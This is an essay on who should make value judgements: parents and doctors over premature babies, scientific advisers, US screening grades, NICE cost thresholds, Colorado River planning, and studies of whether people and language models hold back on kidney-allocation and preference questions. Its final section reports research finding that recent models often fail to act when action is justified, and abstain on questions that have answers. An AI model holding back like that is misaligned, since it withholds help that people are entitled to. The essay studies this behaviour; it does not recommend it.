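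The respondents also treated the lower limit as more flexible than the guidance does. One case was a small boy at 23 weeks 4 days whose mother had not had steroids, and 91 per cent placed him at extremely high risk. Only 58 per cent would have planned comfort care, and 92 per cent of those would have given intensive care if the parents asked. The respondents were firmer about the oldest babies in the survey, twins at 25 weeks. Only 29 per cent of those who advised intensive care for the twins would have agreed to withhold it.

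Labour is sometimes too quick for anyone to consult the parents. BAPM considers it usually reasonable in that case to start treatment and switch to comfort care if the baby responds badly. This default keeps both options open, whereas starting with comfort care would not. But it has drawbacks, as the ethicist Lynn Gillam points out in a paper with colleagues. The baby undergoes painful procedures in the meantime, and parents and staff may find it harder to stop a ventilator than never to start one, even if the two are ethically equivalent.

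### What entitles parents to decide, and where does it end?

English law uses the best-interests standard. If parents and doctors cannot agree, the High Court decides what is best for the child, and it considers the parents' views but need not follow them. BAPM justifies its bands by the same standard. It considers comfort care to be in the baby's interests when the risk is above 90 per cent, and intensive care when the risk is below 50 per cent. Between those levels, it considers the better option uncertain. On this account, parents decide only because nobody can show that one option is better for the baby.

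Critics think the best-interests standard is too demanding. *Harm is all you need* describes their complaint that parents with several children cannot do what is best for each of them at once, let alone look after themselves. The bioethicist Douglas Diekema accepts best interests as a guide for making decisions, but not as the test for overruling them. He argues that the state should override a parent's refusal of treatment only to prevent significant harm to the child.

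Gillam's "zone of parental discretion" builds on this harm threshold. Parents have a strong claim to decide for their child, and others should accept a decision that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. Doctors should overrule parents only if they are sure enough that the decision is bad enough. Gillam defines harm as a significant and reasonably predictable setback to the child's interests.

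These grounds can lead to different upper limits. In another of BAPM's worked cases, a well-grown girl is about to be born at 23 weeks 6 days in a suitable hospital. Her risk is moderate, but her mother fears severe disability and asks for comfort care. BAPM says that staff should explore the mother's concerns and recommend intensive care, which they could withdraw later. The mother agrees in this example. If she had still refused, staff could have offered a second opinion and used guidance on resolving conflict, but BAPM does not say who would make the final decision.

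Wilkinson and Gillam disagree about a similar case, a baby at 24 weeks whose parents had at first refused treatment. Wilkinson thinks doctors would have been justified in overruling a continued refusal if the baby had a better than even chance of surviving without profound impairment. Gillam would not have overruled it on the facts available, because the choice was between a short life with little suffering and months of painful treatment with an unpredictable result. Gillam also argues that doctors should compare realistic alternatives, and that intensive care against the parents' wishes means a baby in hospital with distressed or absent parents, and perhaps a disabled child in a succession of foster homes.

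That is a good reason not to assume that treatment is better whenever the odds pass 50 per cent. It is much less convincing for an average baby at 26 weeks, who has a 78 per cent chance of surviving without severe impairment. Losing that chance is a very large setback, so Gillam's zone must end somewhere, but the theory gives no figure for the cutoff.

*How should we decide how to treat the child* (Archard, Cave and Brierley, 2023) defends the best interests standard and objects that a harm threshold does not by itself give parents any authority. If parents and doctors prefer different treatments and both are harmless, the threshold rules out neither, so we need a separate reason to follow the parents. One common reason is that people may run their own lives, but a child's life is not the parents' own. Another is that parents know their children best. Archard and colleagues reply that knowing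 a child's likes and fears is different from knowing what is good for the child. This reply is especially strong for extremely premature babies, because the parents have not yet met the baby.

Gillam can give the better reason that the parents will care for the child for years, and their willingness to do so affects how the child's life goes. This supports giving them real discretion, but only as far as it serves the child. It therefore supports discretion in the broad middle of the grey zone more strongly than it supports a right to refuse treatment that would very probably succeed.

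Harm is also no more precise a test than best interests. Wilkinson, who favours the harm threshold, concedes that it may be just as vague. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* describes a German case in which deaf parents refused a cochlear implant, a device that gives some hearing, for their youngest child. The court weighed the effect on family life as well as the loss of hearing, and found that the refusal did not cross the harm threshold. A Dutch court might have ordered the operation, because the Dutch threshold depends only on the child's health.

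A harm threshold would affect the lower limit too. Parents who want treatment for a baby with a 7 per cent chance can argue that it is hard to harm a child by trying to prevent its death. Doctors would have to show that the pain of intensive care is itself a significant harm, whereas now they need only show that comfort care is better. English courts have refused to adopt a harm threshold. In *Yates v Great Ormond Street Hospital*, where parents wanted a treatment that the doctors opposed, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the test is the child's best interests.

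Many doctors nevertheless act as if parents had the wider discretion. Stanak cites an Australian survey in which 96 per cent of doctors would have followed a family's wish to withhold intensive care, although 77 per cent believed that resuscitation was in the baby's interests. Doctors may defer out of respect for parents or reluctance to confront them. In a scheme that Stanak reproduces, the neonatologist Berger allows for such cases by splitting the grey zone in two. In one half, doctors recommend against intensive care but will give it if parents want it, and in the other they recommend it but will accept a refusal.

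## What do scientific advisers and public bodies leave to others?

Parents in the grey zone make the final choice, but doctors make a value judgement when they choose which figures to give them. Scientific advisers face the same problem on a larger scale. Officials usually want advisers to supply the facts and leave value judgements to someone with the authority to make them. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether advisers can do that.

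### Does accepting a hypothesis require a value judgement?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner argued that scientists cannot leave value judgments entirely to others. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We demand much more evidence about the drug because a mistake could kill people. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of drawing a false conclusion from incomplete evidence.

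Chow's rule gives the same result in numbers. If passing a dangerous drug is 99 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, a scientist should accept that the drug is safe only when the probability is above 99 per cent. If shipping faulty buckles is only as bad as scrapping good ones, 50 per cent is enough.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. The people who use those probabilities can then judge for themselves how bad each kind of error would be. For example, a batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a mistake about its safety would be much worse if it went to children. The scientist who tests the batch may not know who will receive it, so there is no single level of harm to take into account. On this view, an adviser to the clinic described earlier would report a 20 per cent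 chance of disease without saying how bad it would be to miss a case.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97 per cent, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that people can have a degree of belief without accepting a further hypothesis about what it is. That seems right about private belief, but an adviser also has to choose what to publish.

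Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 with an example from research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists classified slides of rat livers as malignant, benign or normal, and they disagreed about some of the slides. Calling the doubtful slides malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needlessly strict rules, while calling them benign may leave people exposed to a poison. The regulator who receives the final risk estimate cannot undo all these choices, so scientists cannot leave the value judgments entirely to the regulator.

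Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh the consequences of error when setting the burden of proof. Values may affect how much evidence is enough, but they must not count as evidence. A pathologist who fears dioxin may demand strong proof that it is safe, but may not treat that fear as a sign that it is dangerous. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* argues on similar grounds that experts should abandon the "value-free ideal", the view that moral and political values have no place in judging evidence. It also argues that another ideal can protect the integrity of their reasoning. An adviser who follows Douglas may state a firm conclusion, but is then responsible for the values that went into it.

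*The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a review of Douglas's work in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that letting advisers make such value judgments invites "an even greater politicization of scientific advice". Douglas imagines a case of air pollution with a cheap remedy, which policymakers would probably adopt anyway. If the remedy were expensive and some people stood to lose by it, it is unclear what the adviser should do. This is a good objection to letting advisers weigh asthma against jobs, since nobody elected them to do so, but it doesn't help the pathologist, who still has to decide how to classify the doubtful slides.

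Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, takes the middle position that scientists should minimise the influence of such values when they accept or reject claims, even if they cannot eliminate it. The pathologist could do this, for example, by classifying the doubtful slides both ways and reporting both risk estimates. If the regulator would set the same limit with either estimate, nobody has to choose between them.

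Even an adviser whose data are all clear-cut has to put the results into a form that officials can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that in practice advisers cannot take even this step without making value judgements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66 per cent and "more likely than not" if it is above 50 per cent. Suppose a scientist estimates that the probability is between 60 and 75 per cent. "Likely" may overstate it and "more likely than not" may understate it, so the scientist has to consider which misunderstanding would do more harm.

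The scientist could avoid choosing a category by reporting the whole range, if officials would read it. But a report cannot include everything a scientist believes, and any simplification will mislead some readers. On Steele's account, advisers can still leave the policy to others, but they should admit that they chose the category partly by judging how harmful an error would be.

Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal by recommending that advisers make weaker claims. An adviser who is unsure whether the sea will rise by 60 centimetres can say that a rise of between 20 centimetres and 2 metres is possible. If the claim is weak enough, it is as secure as the everyday facts everyone relies on, and nobody needs to consider the consequences of error before accepting it. Betz points out that advisers can express uncertainty with ranges like this without giving any probabilities, so they don't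 have to force their beliefs into Steele's categories.

Betz's advice resembles the unanimity rule, because the adviser asserts only what would be safe to assert on any reasonable view of the harms. It also has a similar drawback. Engineers designing a sea wall cannot do much with a range of 20 centimetres to 2 metres, and if the adviser says nothing more, they may build for whatever height they used last time. The advice works best when the same decision is right across the whole range. Otherwise someone has to go beyond what is certain, and the adviser may know more than anyone else about which part of the range is plausible.

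### Insufficient evidence or a close call?

The value judgements that Steele describes are small compared with the final decision, so it is still worth keeping the two apart. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a volunteer panel of experts in preventive medicine and primary care, does this with letter grades. It makes recommendations about screening, counselling and preventive drugs for people who have no symptoms:

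| Grade | What the Task Force has concluded | Advice to doctors |
|---|---|---|
| A | high certainty of a substantial net benefit | offer it |
| B | at least moderate certainty of a net benefit that is at least moderate | offer it |
| C | at least moderate certainty of a small net benefit | offer it to selected patients, depending on their circumstances and preferences |
| D | at least moderate certainty of no net benefit, or of net harm | discourage it |
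| I | too little evidence to compare benefits and harms | no recommendation for or against |

In 2022 the Task Force gave a C grade to daily low-dose aspirin for people aged 40 to 59 who have not had cardiovascular disease but have at least a 10 per cent risk of it over ten years. Aspirin prevents some heart attacks and strokes but causes some serious bleeding. The Task Force judged the net benefit small and advised that each person should decide individually. It added that people who are willing to take a pill every day and are not at increased risk of bleeding are more likely to benefit.

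In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force gave mammograms for women aged 75 or over an I grade, meaning insufficient evidence, because the screening trials had not enrolled them. A new trial could show whether screening helps these women. Another aspirin trial could refine the estimates of benefit and harm, but each patient would still have to judge how bad a bleed is compared with a heart attack.

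A C leaves the decision to the patient, while an I leaves researchers to gather more evidence. The two letters distinguish a dispute about weightings from uncertainty about facts, and the kidney procedure could do the same if it recorded them separately. Someone still has to decide in either case. A woman of 76, for example, has to choose whether to have a mammogram before any new trial reports its results.

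The boundary between B and C is harder to defend as a finding of fact. The Task Force gave mammograms for women in their forties a C in 2009 and 2016, then raised the grade to B in 2024. Its modellers estimated that screening every two years from age 40 instead of 50 would prevent about 1.3 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime. It would also cause more false alarms and some unnecessary treatment. A model can estimate these effects, but whether the net benefit is "small" or "moderate" depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a death.

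The grade also affects what people pay. The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, requires most private insurers to cover services graded A or B without charge, but not those graded C or I. Patients may therefore have to pay for a service that the Task Force leaves them free to choose. Congress considered this unacceptable for mammograms and wrote into the same law that insurers should disregard the 2009 grade.

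The Task Force answers the charge of hidden values by publishing its methods, inviting public comments on its drafts and explaining its reasons. It also leaves cost out of its grades. These are real safeguards, but a patient who sees only the letter C will not learn how the panel compared a death with a false alarm. The panel also does not have final authority. In 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* that the health secretary can dismiss its members at will and review their recommendations before insurers have to follow them.

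### A range instead of a cut-off

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) considers cost when it advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. When NICE recommends a treatment in a technology appraisal, the NHS must normally pay for it within three months. NICE compares treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, so two years at half of full health also count as one QALY. If a new drug costs £12,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs, it costs £30,000 for each QALY gained.

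In its 2026 manual, NICE gives its committees a range instead of a precise cut-off:

| Cost per QALY gained | How the committee decides |
|---|---|
| under £25,000 | normally on the cost estimate, if the committee trusts it |
| £25,000 to £35,000 | by also discussing the uncertainty, any benefits that the QALY misses, and health inequalities |
| over £35,000 | by the same factors, but with an increasingly strong case required |

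NICE explains that the right limit would be the cost per QALY of the care that a new treatment displaces, since the NHS has a fixed budget. It doesn't know enough about all the competing programmes to calculate this figure precisely, so it uses a range and gives other considerations more influence near the top. The committee still has to decide within the range, but it relies more on judgement about the particular treatment and less on the number than it would with a single limit.

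NICE makes some value judgements before the committee considers the range. It normally counts every QALY equally, but it can multiply the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 if the disease is severe. The higher weight applies when patients on current treatment lose at least 95 per cent of their expected future health, or at least 18 QALYs. With that weight, a drug that costs £51,000 per QALY counts as costing £30,000 per QALY. The usual level is £100,000 per QALY for treatments of very rare diseases that NICE assesses in a separate programme. NICE publishes these figures, so people who disagree with them know exactly what to dispute.

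NICE committees can also defer a final decision when the evidence is too uncertain. If a medicine could plausibly be good value, a committee can recommend "managed access", under which patients receive it for a limited period while researchers collect more data. The committee must expect that the data could settle the question, and collecting them must take no more than five years. Alternatively, it can recommend more research without requiring the NHS to fund the treatment, in which case patients may not get it while they wait. The committee is also supposed to demand more certainty when a treatment would have a larger effect on the NHS budget, which applies Hill's principle about stakes to money.

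### Who should choose the number?

Until 2026, NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold was a lower range, £20,000 to £30,000, which only its board could change. NICE formally adopted this range in 2004 because it matched the pattern of its committees' earlier decisions, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). The range therefore kept whatever balance those committees had struck between cost and health, much as Wilkinson's bands of risk preserved existing judgements about premature babies.

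The government decided on the increase and announced it in December 2025 as part of a deal with the United States, which agreed to charge no tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for at least three years. Ministers also wanted to attract investment by drug companies. They then changed the law so that the health secretary can tell NICE what threshold to use, under regulations due to take effect on 24 March 2026 (UK government, 2026). NICE has since put the new range of £25,000 to £35,000 into its manual and applies it to new and ongoing appraisals.

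NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result, in addition to the roughly 70 it already approves. Dowdall (2026), in *Breast cancer drug Enhertu recommended for NHS use*, reports that NICE recommended the drug in September 2026 after rejecting it in 2024. IBTimes UK's *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago After Trump Deal* (2026) attributes the change to both a new deal on the drug and the higher threshold.

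In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), ministers defend their new power by arguing that the share of the health budget to spend on new treatments is a matter of public policy, which an elected government should decide. They cannot tell NICE what to recommend about a particular drug. NICE accepts that the government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends on health. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, says that ministers arguably should set the threshold, but points out that they have no transparent process for reviewing the evidence before they change it.

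Most of the 203 people and organisations that answered the government's consultation were less happy, and many feared political interference. Seventy-six per cent opposed a plan to release NICE from its duty to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction. The government kept the plan, arguing that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision made by ministers. According to the UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026), a joint scrutiny committee found that the regulations made "unusual or unexpected use" of the legal power that authorised them. A House of Lords scrutiny committee complained that the government had not explained the policy clearly enough.

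Some health economists object to the threshold itself. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, cite estimates that the NHS can gain a QALY for about £13,000 by spending more on existing care. By that estimate, even the old range was too high. They argue that if trade negotiations determine the threshold, there is little point in carefully measuring costs and benefits to compare with it.

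The earlier drug, which adds 0.4 QALYs for £12,000, shows what is at issue. To work out the net effect on the nation's health, NICE subtracts the QALYs that the same money would have produced elsewhere. When it adjusts for severity or similar factors, it normally makes this calculation at both ends of its range:

| Assumed cost of a QALY elsewhere | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net effect per patient |
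|---|---|---|
| £35,000 | 0.34 | gain of 0.06 |
| £25,000 | 0.48 | loss of 0.08 |
| £13,000 | 0.92 | loss of 0.52 |

NICE's manual describes a positive result as an increase in the health of the whole population. That is true only if displaced care costs as much per QALY as the calculation assumes. When ministers raise the threshold to support industry, a drug can appear to improve the nation's health although nothing about hospitals or patients has changed. This is a clear example of a value judgement hidden in a technical setting, because the same number now represents both NHS productivity and the government's wish to encourage drug companies.

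NICE could fix this by using the best estimate of what the NHS loses to calculate the effect on health, and then stating separately how much health the ministers are willing to give up for exports and investment. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues want economists to use such estimates whatever the official threshold is. Ministers would still decide the trade-off, but voters could see how much health was being given up.

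Cross, Claxton and Hill estimate in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that the deal will cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 additional deaths. The estimate covers the whole deal, including a commitment to double the share of national income spent on new medicines, so the higher threshold accounts for only part of it. The estimate also assumes that the NHS gets no extra money to pay for the deal. When they wrote in July 2026, the government had not published its own assessment of these costs. According to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*, the chairs of six parliamentary committees have asked the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, to investigate.

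The people who benefit from a higher threshold are easier to count than those who lose out. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports the drug industry trade body's estimate that the change could help 15,000 patients a year. Patients who lose a scan or an operation because the money went elsewhere will rarely know why. NICE committees publish their reasons and consult on drafts, as the ideal of "accountability for reasonableness" requires, but those reasons concern one treatment at a time and cannot justify the threshold itself.

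### Which plans hold up in most futures?

NICE can at least estimate what a drug will do. Planners who build reservoirs or flood defences often cannot agree even on the probabilities, because so much depends on the climate and the economy decades ahead. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for such problems in the early 2000s. Instead of agreeing on a forecast and then looking for the best plan, analysts start with some plans and look for the futures in which each one fails:

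1. Officials and interest groups list their goals, the available plans and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions that make a plan fail, such as a long drought combined with fast population growth.
4. They improve the plans to cope with those conditions and test them again.
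5. They show officials what the remaining plans would achieve and cost, and the officials choose.

People who disagree about how likely a drought is can still agree that a plan would withstand one. The method also lets people with different priorities find measures they all support, even if for different reasons.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages federal dams, and the seven states that share the Colorado River used this approach in a study completed in 2012 with help from RAND. The river supplies water to nearly 40 million people. Analysts simulated it up to 2060 under many combinations of rainfall, demand and operating rules. One test was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir near Las Vegas, would fall below 1,000 feet above sea level. Without new measures, the lake was vulnerable if the river's average flow fell below about 15 million acre-feet a year, roughly its long-term recorded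 average, and flow also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year dry spell. The lake could therefore fall below that level without an extreme change in the climate.

The planners then grouped possible remedies into four portfolios. One prioritized measures that were technically reliable, and another prioritized measures that used little energy and did less harm to the environment. The third contained everything in either of these, and the fourth contained only what they had in common, including water conservation in cities and on farms. People with either set of priorities could therefore support the fourth portfolio's measures without settling their disagreement. The study did not recommend any of the four. Larger portfolios protected the system in more futures but cost more, and the analysts left the governments to decide how much reliability was worth paying for.

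Analysts who use this method still have to make value judgements about which futures to include and what counts as failure. A water level of 1,000 feet matters a lot to Las Vegas, but someone who cares mainly about the river's fish would choose a different test. The Colorado study tracked power generation, recreation and wildlife as well as water supply, which reduces the problem, but each of those measures needs its own definition of failure. The method's defenders answer that the people affected help choose the tests at the start and can ask for new ones after seeing the results. That is a good answer if all the affected groups take part and have enough expertise to question the model.

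The method also relies on officials to make the choice that analysts leave to them. The rules for sharing shortages on the Colorado River were due to expire in 2026, and in November 2025 the seven states missed a federal deadline for agreeing on new ones. Despite years of shared analysis, they could not agree on who should give up water.

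## Do people and AI models hold back when values conflict?

The Colorado River analysts set out to compare plans and leave the choice to governments. Everyday decisions usually aren't divided this way, so people and the AI models they consult have to identify for themselves when a choice depends on disputed values before they can decline to make it. Researchers have tested whether people and models do this by asking them which of two patients should get a kidney.

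### What happens when people may flip a coin?

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked Americans in an online survey to make 15 hypothetical choices, each between two patients who needed the same kidney. They described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and explained that the patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient. Another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, which settled the case immediately without them having to pick a patient.

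The table counts votes across all 15 questions. The "majority patient" is the one who got more votes, and this was the same patient in both groups on every question.

| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

Researchers who study preferences often assume that people are undecided only when the options seem about equally good. If so, either of two simple ways of handling the coin flips should reproduce the votes of the group that had to choose. Dropping the flips gives the majority patient 89 per cent of the remaining votes, and counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives 77 per cent. In the group that had to choose, the figure was 83 per cent, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both methods with a statistical test. The test treats all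 the votes as independent, although each person cast 15, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

The 83 per cent figure suggests that many people who flipped a coin leaned towards one patient. If the two groups had similar views, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have been votes for the majority patient had there been no coin. On one question, 35 of the 62 people flipped a coin, 22 chose one patient and five chose the other. In the group without a coin, 54 of 60 chose the same patient as the 22. A survey without the coin would therefore show 90 per cent agreement, even though most people would rather not make the choice.

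The way analysts count undecided people can also change who wins. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, 16 voters prefer X to Y by 10 to 6 when they must choose. When they may stay undecided, X gets four votes, Y gets five and seven people are undecided. If analysts split those seven evenly, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5.

### Different reasons, different thresholds

People might flip a coin for several reasons, and McElfresh and colleagues turned five of them into mathematical models. Each model gives every patient a score and has its own threshold:

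| Reason | The person tends to flip when |
|---|---|
| Small difference | the scores differ by less than the threshold |
| Large difference | the scores differ by more than the threshold |
| Neither is good enough | both scores are below the threshold |
| Both are too good to reject | both scores are above the threshold |
| Conflict between attributes | neither patient is better on every attribute by at least the threshold |

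Suppose someone gives a younger patient who drinks more a score of 8, and an older patient who drinks less a score of 7. Under the small-difference model with a threshold of 2, they would flip a coin because the scores are only 1 apart. They would also flip if patients scoring above 6 were too good to reject, because both do, and under the conflict model, because each patient is better on one attribute. If the older patient's score were 3, only the conflict model would still lead to a flip. In the small-difference model, as with Chang's parity, a slight improvement need not end the indecision, but a gap between two scores can't represent a difference in kind.

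The models also include random error, so the thresholds are not sharp. With a small-difference threshold of 2, the model predicts a coin flip 71 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 1 and 27 per cent of the time when they differ by 3.

To see which model fits, McElfresh and colleagues showed another 132 people 40 randomly generated pairs each, with the option to flip a coin. They excluded the 26 people who never chose the coin. For each of the other 106, they fitted the models to half of the person's answers and tested them on the rest. The small-difference model fitted best for 29 people, "both are too good to reject" for 22, the large-difference model for 11, and "neither is good enough" for eight. A small neural network fitted best for 30, but it had mostly memorised their answers, and on new answers it typically did worse than a model that answered at random.

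The conflict model was not the best fit for anyone, which is surprising because it comes closest to the idea that people hold back when values conflict. But the researchers tested only one strict version of the model. That version would not fit well for someone who flips a coin when two important attributes conflict but ignores a difference of one drink.

The models were also hard to tell apart with only 20 answers from each person. On new answers, the best model typically gave the person's actual response a probability of about 44 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for a standard statistical model of choice and 39 per cent for the conflict model. The study is therefore better evidence that people hold back for different reasons than it is of any one person's reason. Some may have thought a coin toss was a fair way to decide, or wanted to avoid responsibility for a death.

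### Do language models use the coin?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to nine language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are now several generations old.

The models rarely chose to flip the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still far less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin-flip option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

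The result depended slightly on the set-up. When the researchers removed the record of earlier questions and answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin on two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so on one such pair. With only one difference between the patients, no attributes conflicted, so the models may have been responding to how small the difference was.

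When they had to choose, people picked the less popular patient in 17 per cent of their answers. Eight of the models, which answered each question 60 times, did so in 0.2 to 6 per cent of theirs. Critics of such comparisons object that asking one model 60 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that one model may advise a whole population, so it matters whether its answers reflect the population's range of views. The objection is weaker for coin flips, because most individuals use the coin at least sometimes. A model that never flips the coin resembles the 26 of 132 people in the earlier study who never did.

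The researchers also tried to teach indecision to four open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 27B). They trained the models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people and tested them on each person's remaining ten. Before training, none of the models flipped the coin, and they predicted between 41 and 46 per cent of the human answers correctly. After training, they flipped it often and predicted 56 to 66 per cent correctly, and their preferences about drinking and dependants moved closer to people's. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 64 per cent.

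But the models didn't learn when to flip the coin. More than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. If these people flipped as often as those in the first study, about 30 per cent of the time, then 70 per cent of random flips would fall in such cases. The models also missed more than 75 per cent of the flips that people made. Some errors are unavoidable, because people differ and the prompt describes the patients, not the person answering.

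These results provide little evidence about current models, and many newer moral tests don't provide it either because they don't let a model hold back. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) requires a "yes" or "no" answer and a reason. One prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) allows only "A" or "B" and forbids the model to begin with "I cannot".

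### Filling the gaps with assumptions

Newer studies test the related skill of noticing when someone's stated preferences don't settle a question. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They compared questions that the stated preferences answer with similar questions that the preferences leave open.

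Suppose someone ranks four items, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer A and D together or B and C together, because A is better than both B and C but D is worse than both. In cases like this, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20. This choice assumes that the best item outweighs everything else, which the user never said, and the models seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

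On questions with no determinate answer, accuracy was much lower than on matched questions with one, and in several settings it was close to zero. Hosseini and colleagues counted an answer as wrong even if the assumption behind it was stated, but counting those answers as correct barely changed the gap.

The models made different mistakes. When the researchers gave them only some of a person's comparisons between items, Claude and Gemini tended to commit to an answer that didn't follow from them, for instance by counting how many others each item beat. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b often said the answer was unknown before checking all the comparisons, so they did well on questions that couldn't be answered but poorly on some that could.

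Adding "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of possible answers helped on some tasks. But on the partial comparisons, it also led Claude to choose that option when the information was sufficient. Similarly, some tasks asked the models to match people or allocate goods under rules that sometimes had no solution. Allowing the models to report that no solution existed helped them spot impossible cases, but they also began to report this in cases that had a solution. An "uncertain" option can therefore increase the number of abstentions without improving the choice of when to abstain.

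Letting the models write and run programs did not solve the problem either. It eliminated errors caused by long lists of preferences. But on open questions, such as how bundles compare, the answers were always wrong because the models built their assumptions into the programs.

### When is there no need to ask?

A gap in someone's preferences matters only if filling it could change the decision. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a test. A model should act if at least one action is acceptable however the gap is filled. It should ask if each way of filling the gap has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them. If no action can meet the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

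The same test applies to an unsettled objective. Suppose Ana and Ben score three flats, and haven't said whether they want the highest total or the best result for whoever is less happy:

| Flat | Ana | Ben | Total | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 |

An assistant that applies the unanimity rule to this conversation can book flat A without asking which objective they prefer, because flat A is best on both. If Ben gave flat C a score of 6, flat C would have the highest total, 16, but flat A would still have the highest minimum score. The assistant would then have to ask.

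Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b on 4,320 problems. In half of them the model should act, and in the other half it should ask a question or propose a change. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6 per cent of the time, with 321 errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors. Most of these errors were failures to act when action was justified. GPT-6 Astra failed to act in 303 such cases (about 14 per cent) and Claude in 468 (about 22 per cent). These two models each missed fewer than 4 per cent of the cases that called for a question or a change.

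This is the opposite of the coin result, where older models almost never held back. The tasks are too different to show a trend, but this result shows that recent models can hold back too much.

The instructions made a large difference. On a subset of 2,160 problems, Li and colleagues spelled out the required form of the answer and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference or objective. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6 to 97.6 per cent, and Claude's from 85.7 to 94.2 per cent. Once the form of the answer was clear, reminding the model that it could ask or propose a change had only a slight effect. Working through the possibilities seems more useful than a general instruction to be careful.

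Each problem given to these models stated the possible objectives or left out a single comparison, so a program could calculate the right answer. An adviser on a moral question lacks this advantage. A doctor who is unsure about an old refusal of antibiotics has no agreed list of objectives, and two doctors may disagree about which objectives to include. The study shows that recent models can usually apply the unanimity rule once someone has supplied the admissible views, but it doesn't test whether they can identify those views.

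### Can training on confidence targets help?

Developers can also use the scoring rule described earlier to train a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a stated target. Previous attempts to make one model follow many targets failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, by researchers at ByteDance and two universities, attributes the failure to the training method, which it corrects.

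In the usual method, the model answers the same question several times and each answer earns a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each one, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose half of the answers are abstentions, which earn 0, and half are wrong. A wrong answer earns −1 at a target of 50 per cent and −9 at a target of 90 per cent. Subtracting the average gives rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 at the 50 per cent target, and 4.5 and −4.5 at the 90 per cent target. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into 1 and −1. The model gets the same signal at both targets, so training does little to make it treat them differently.

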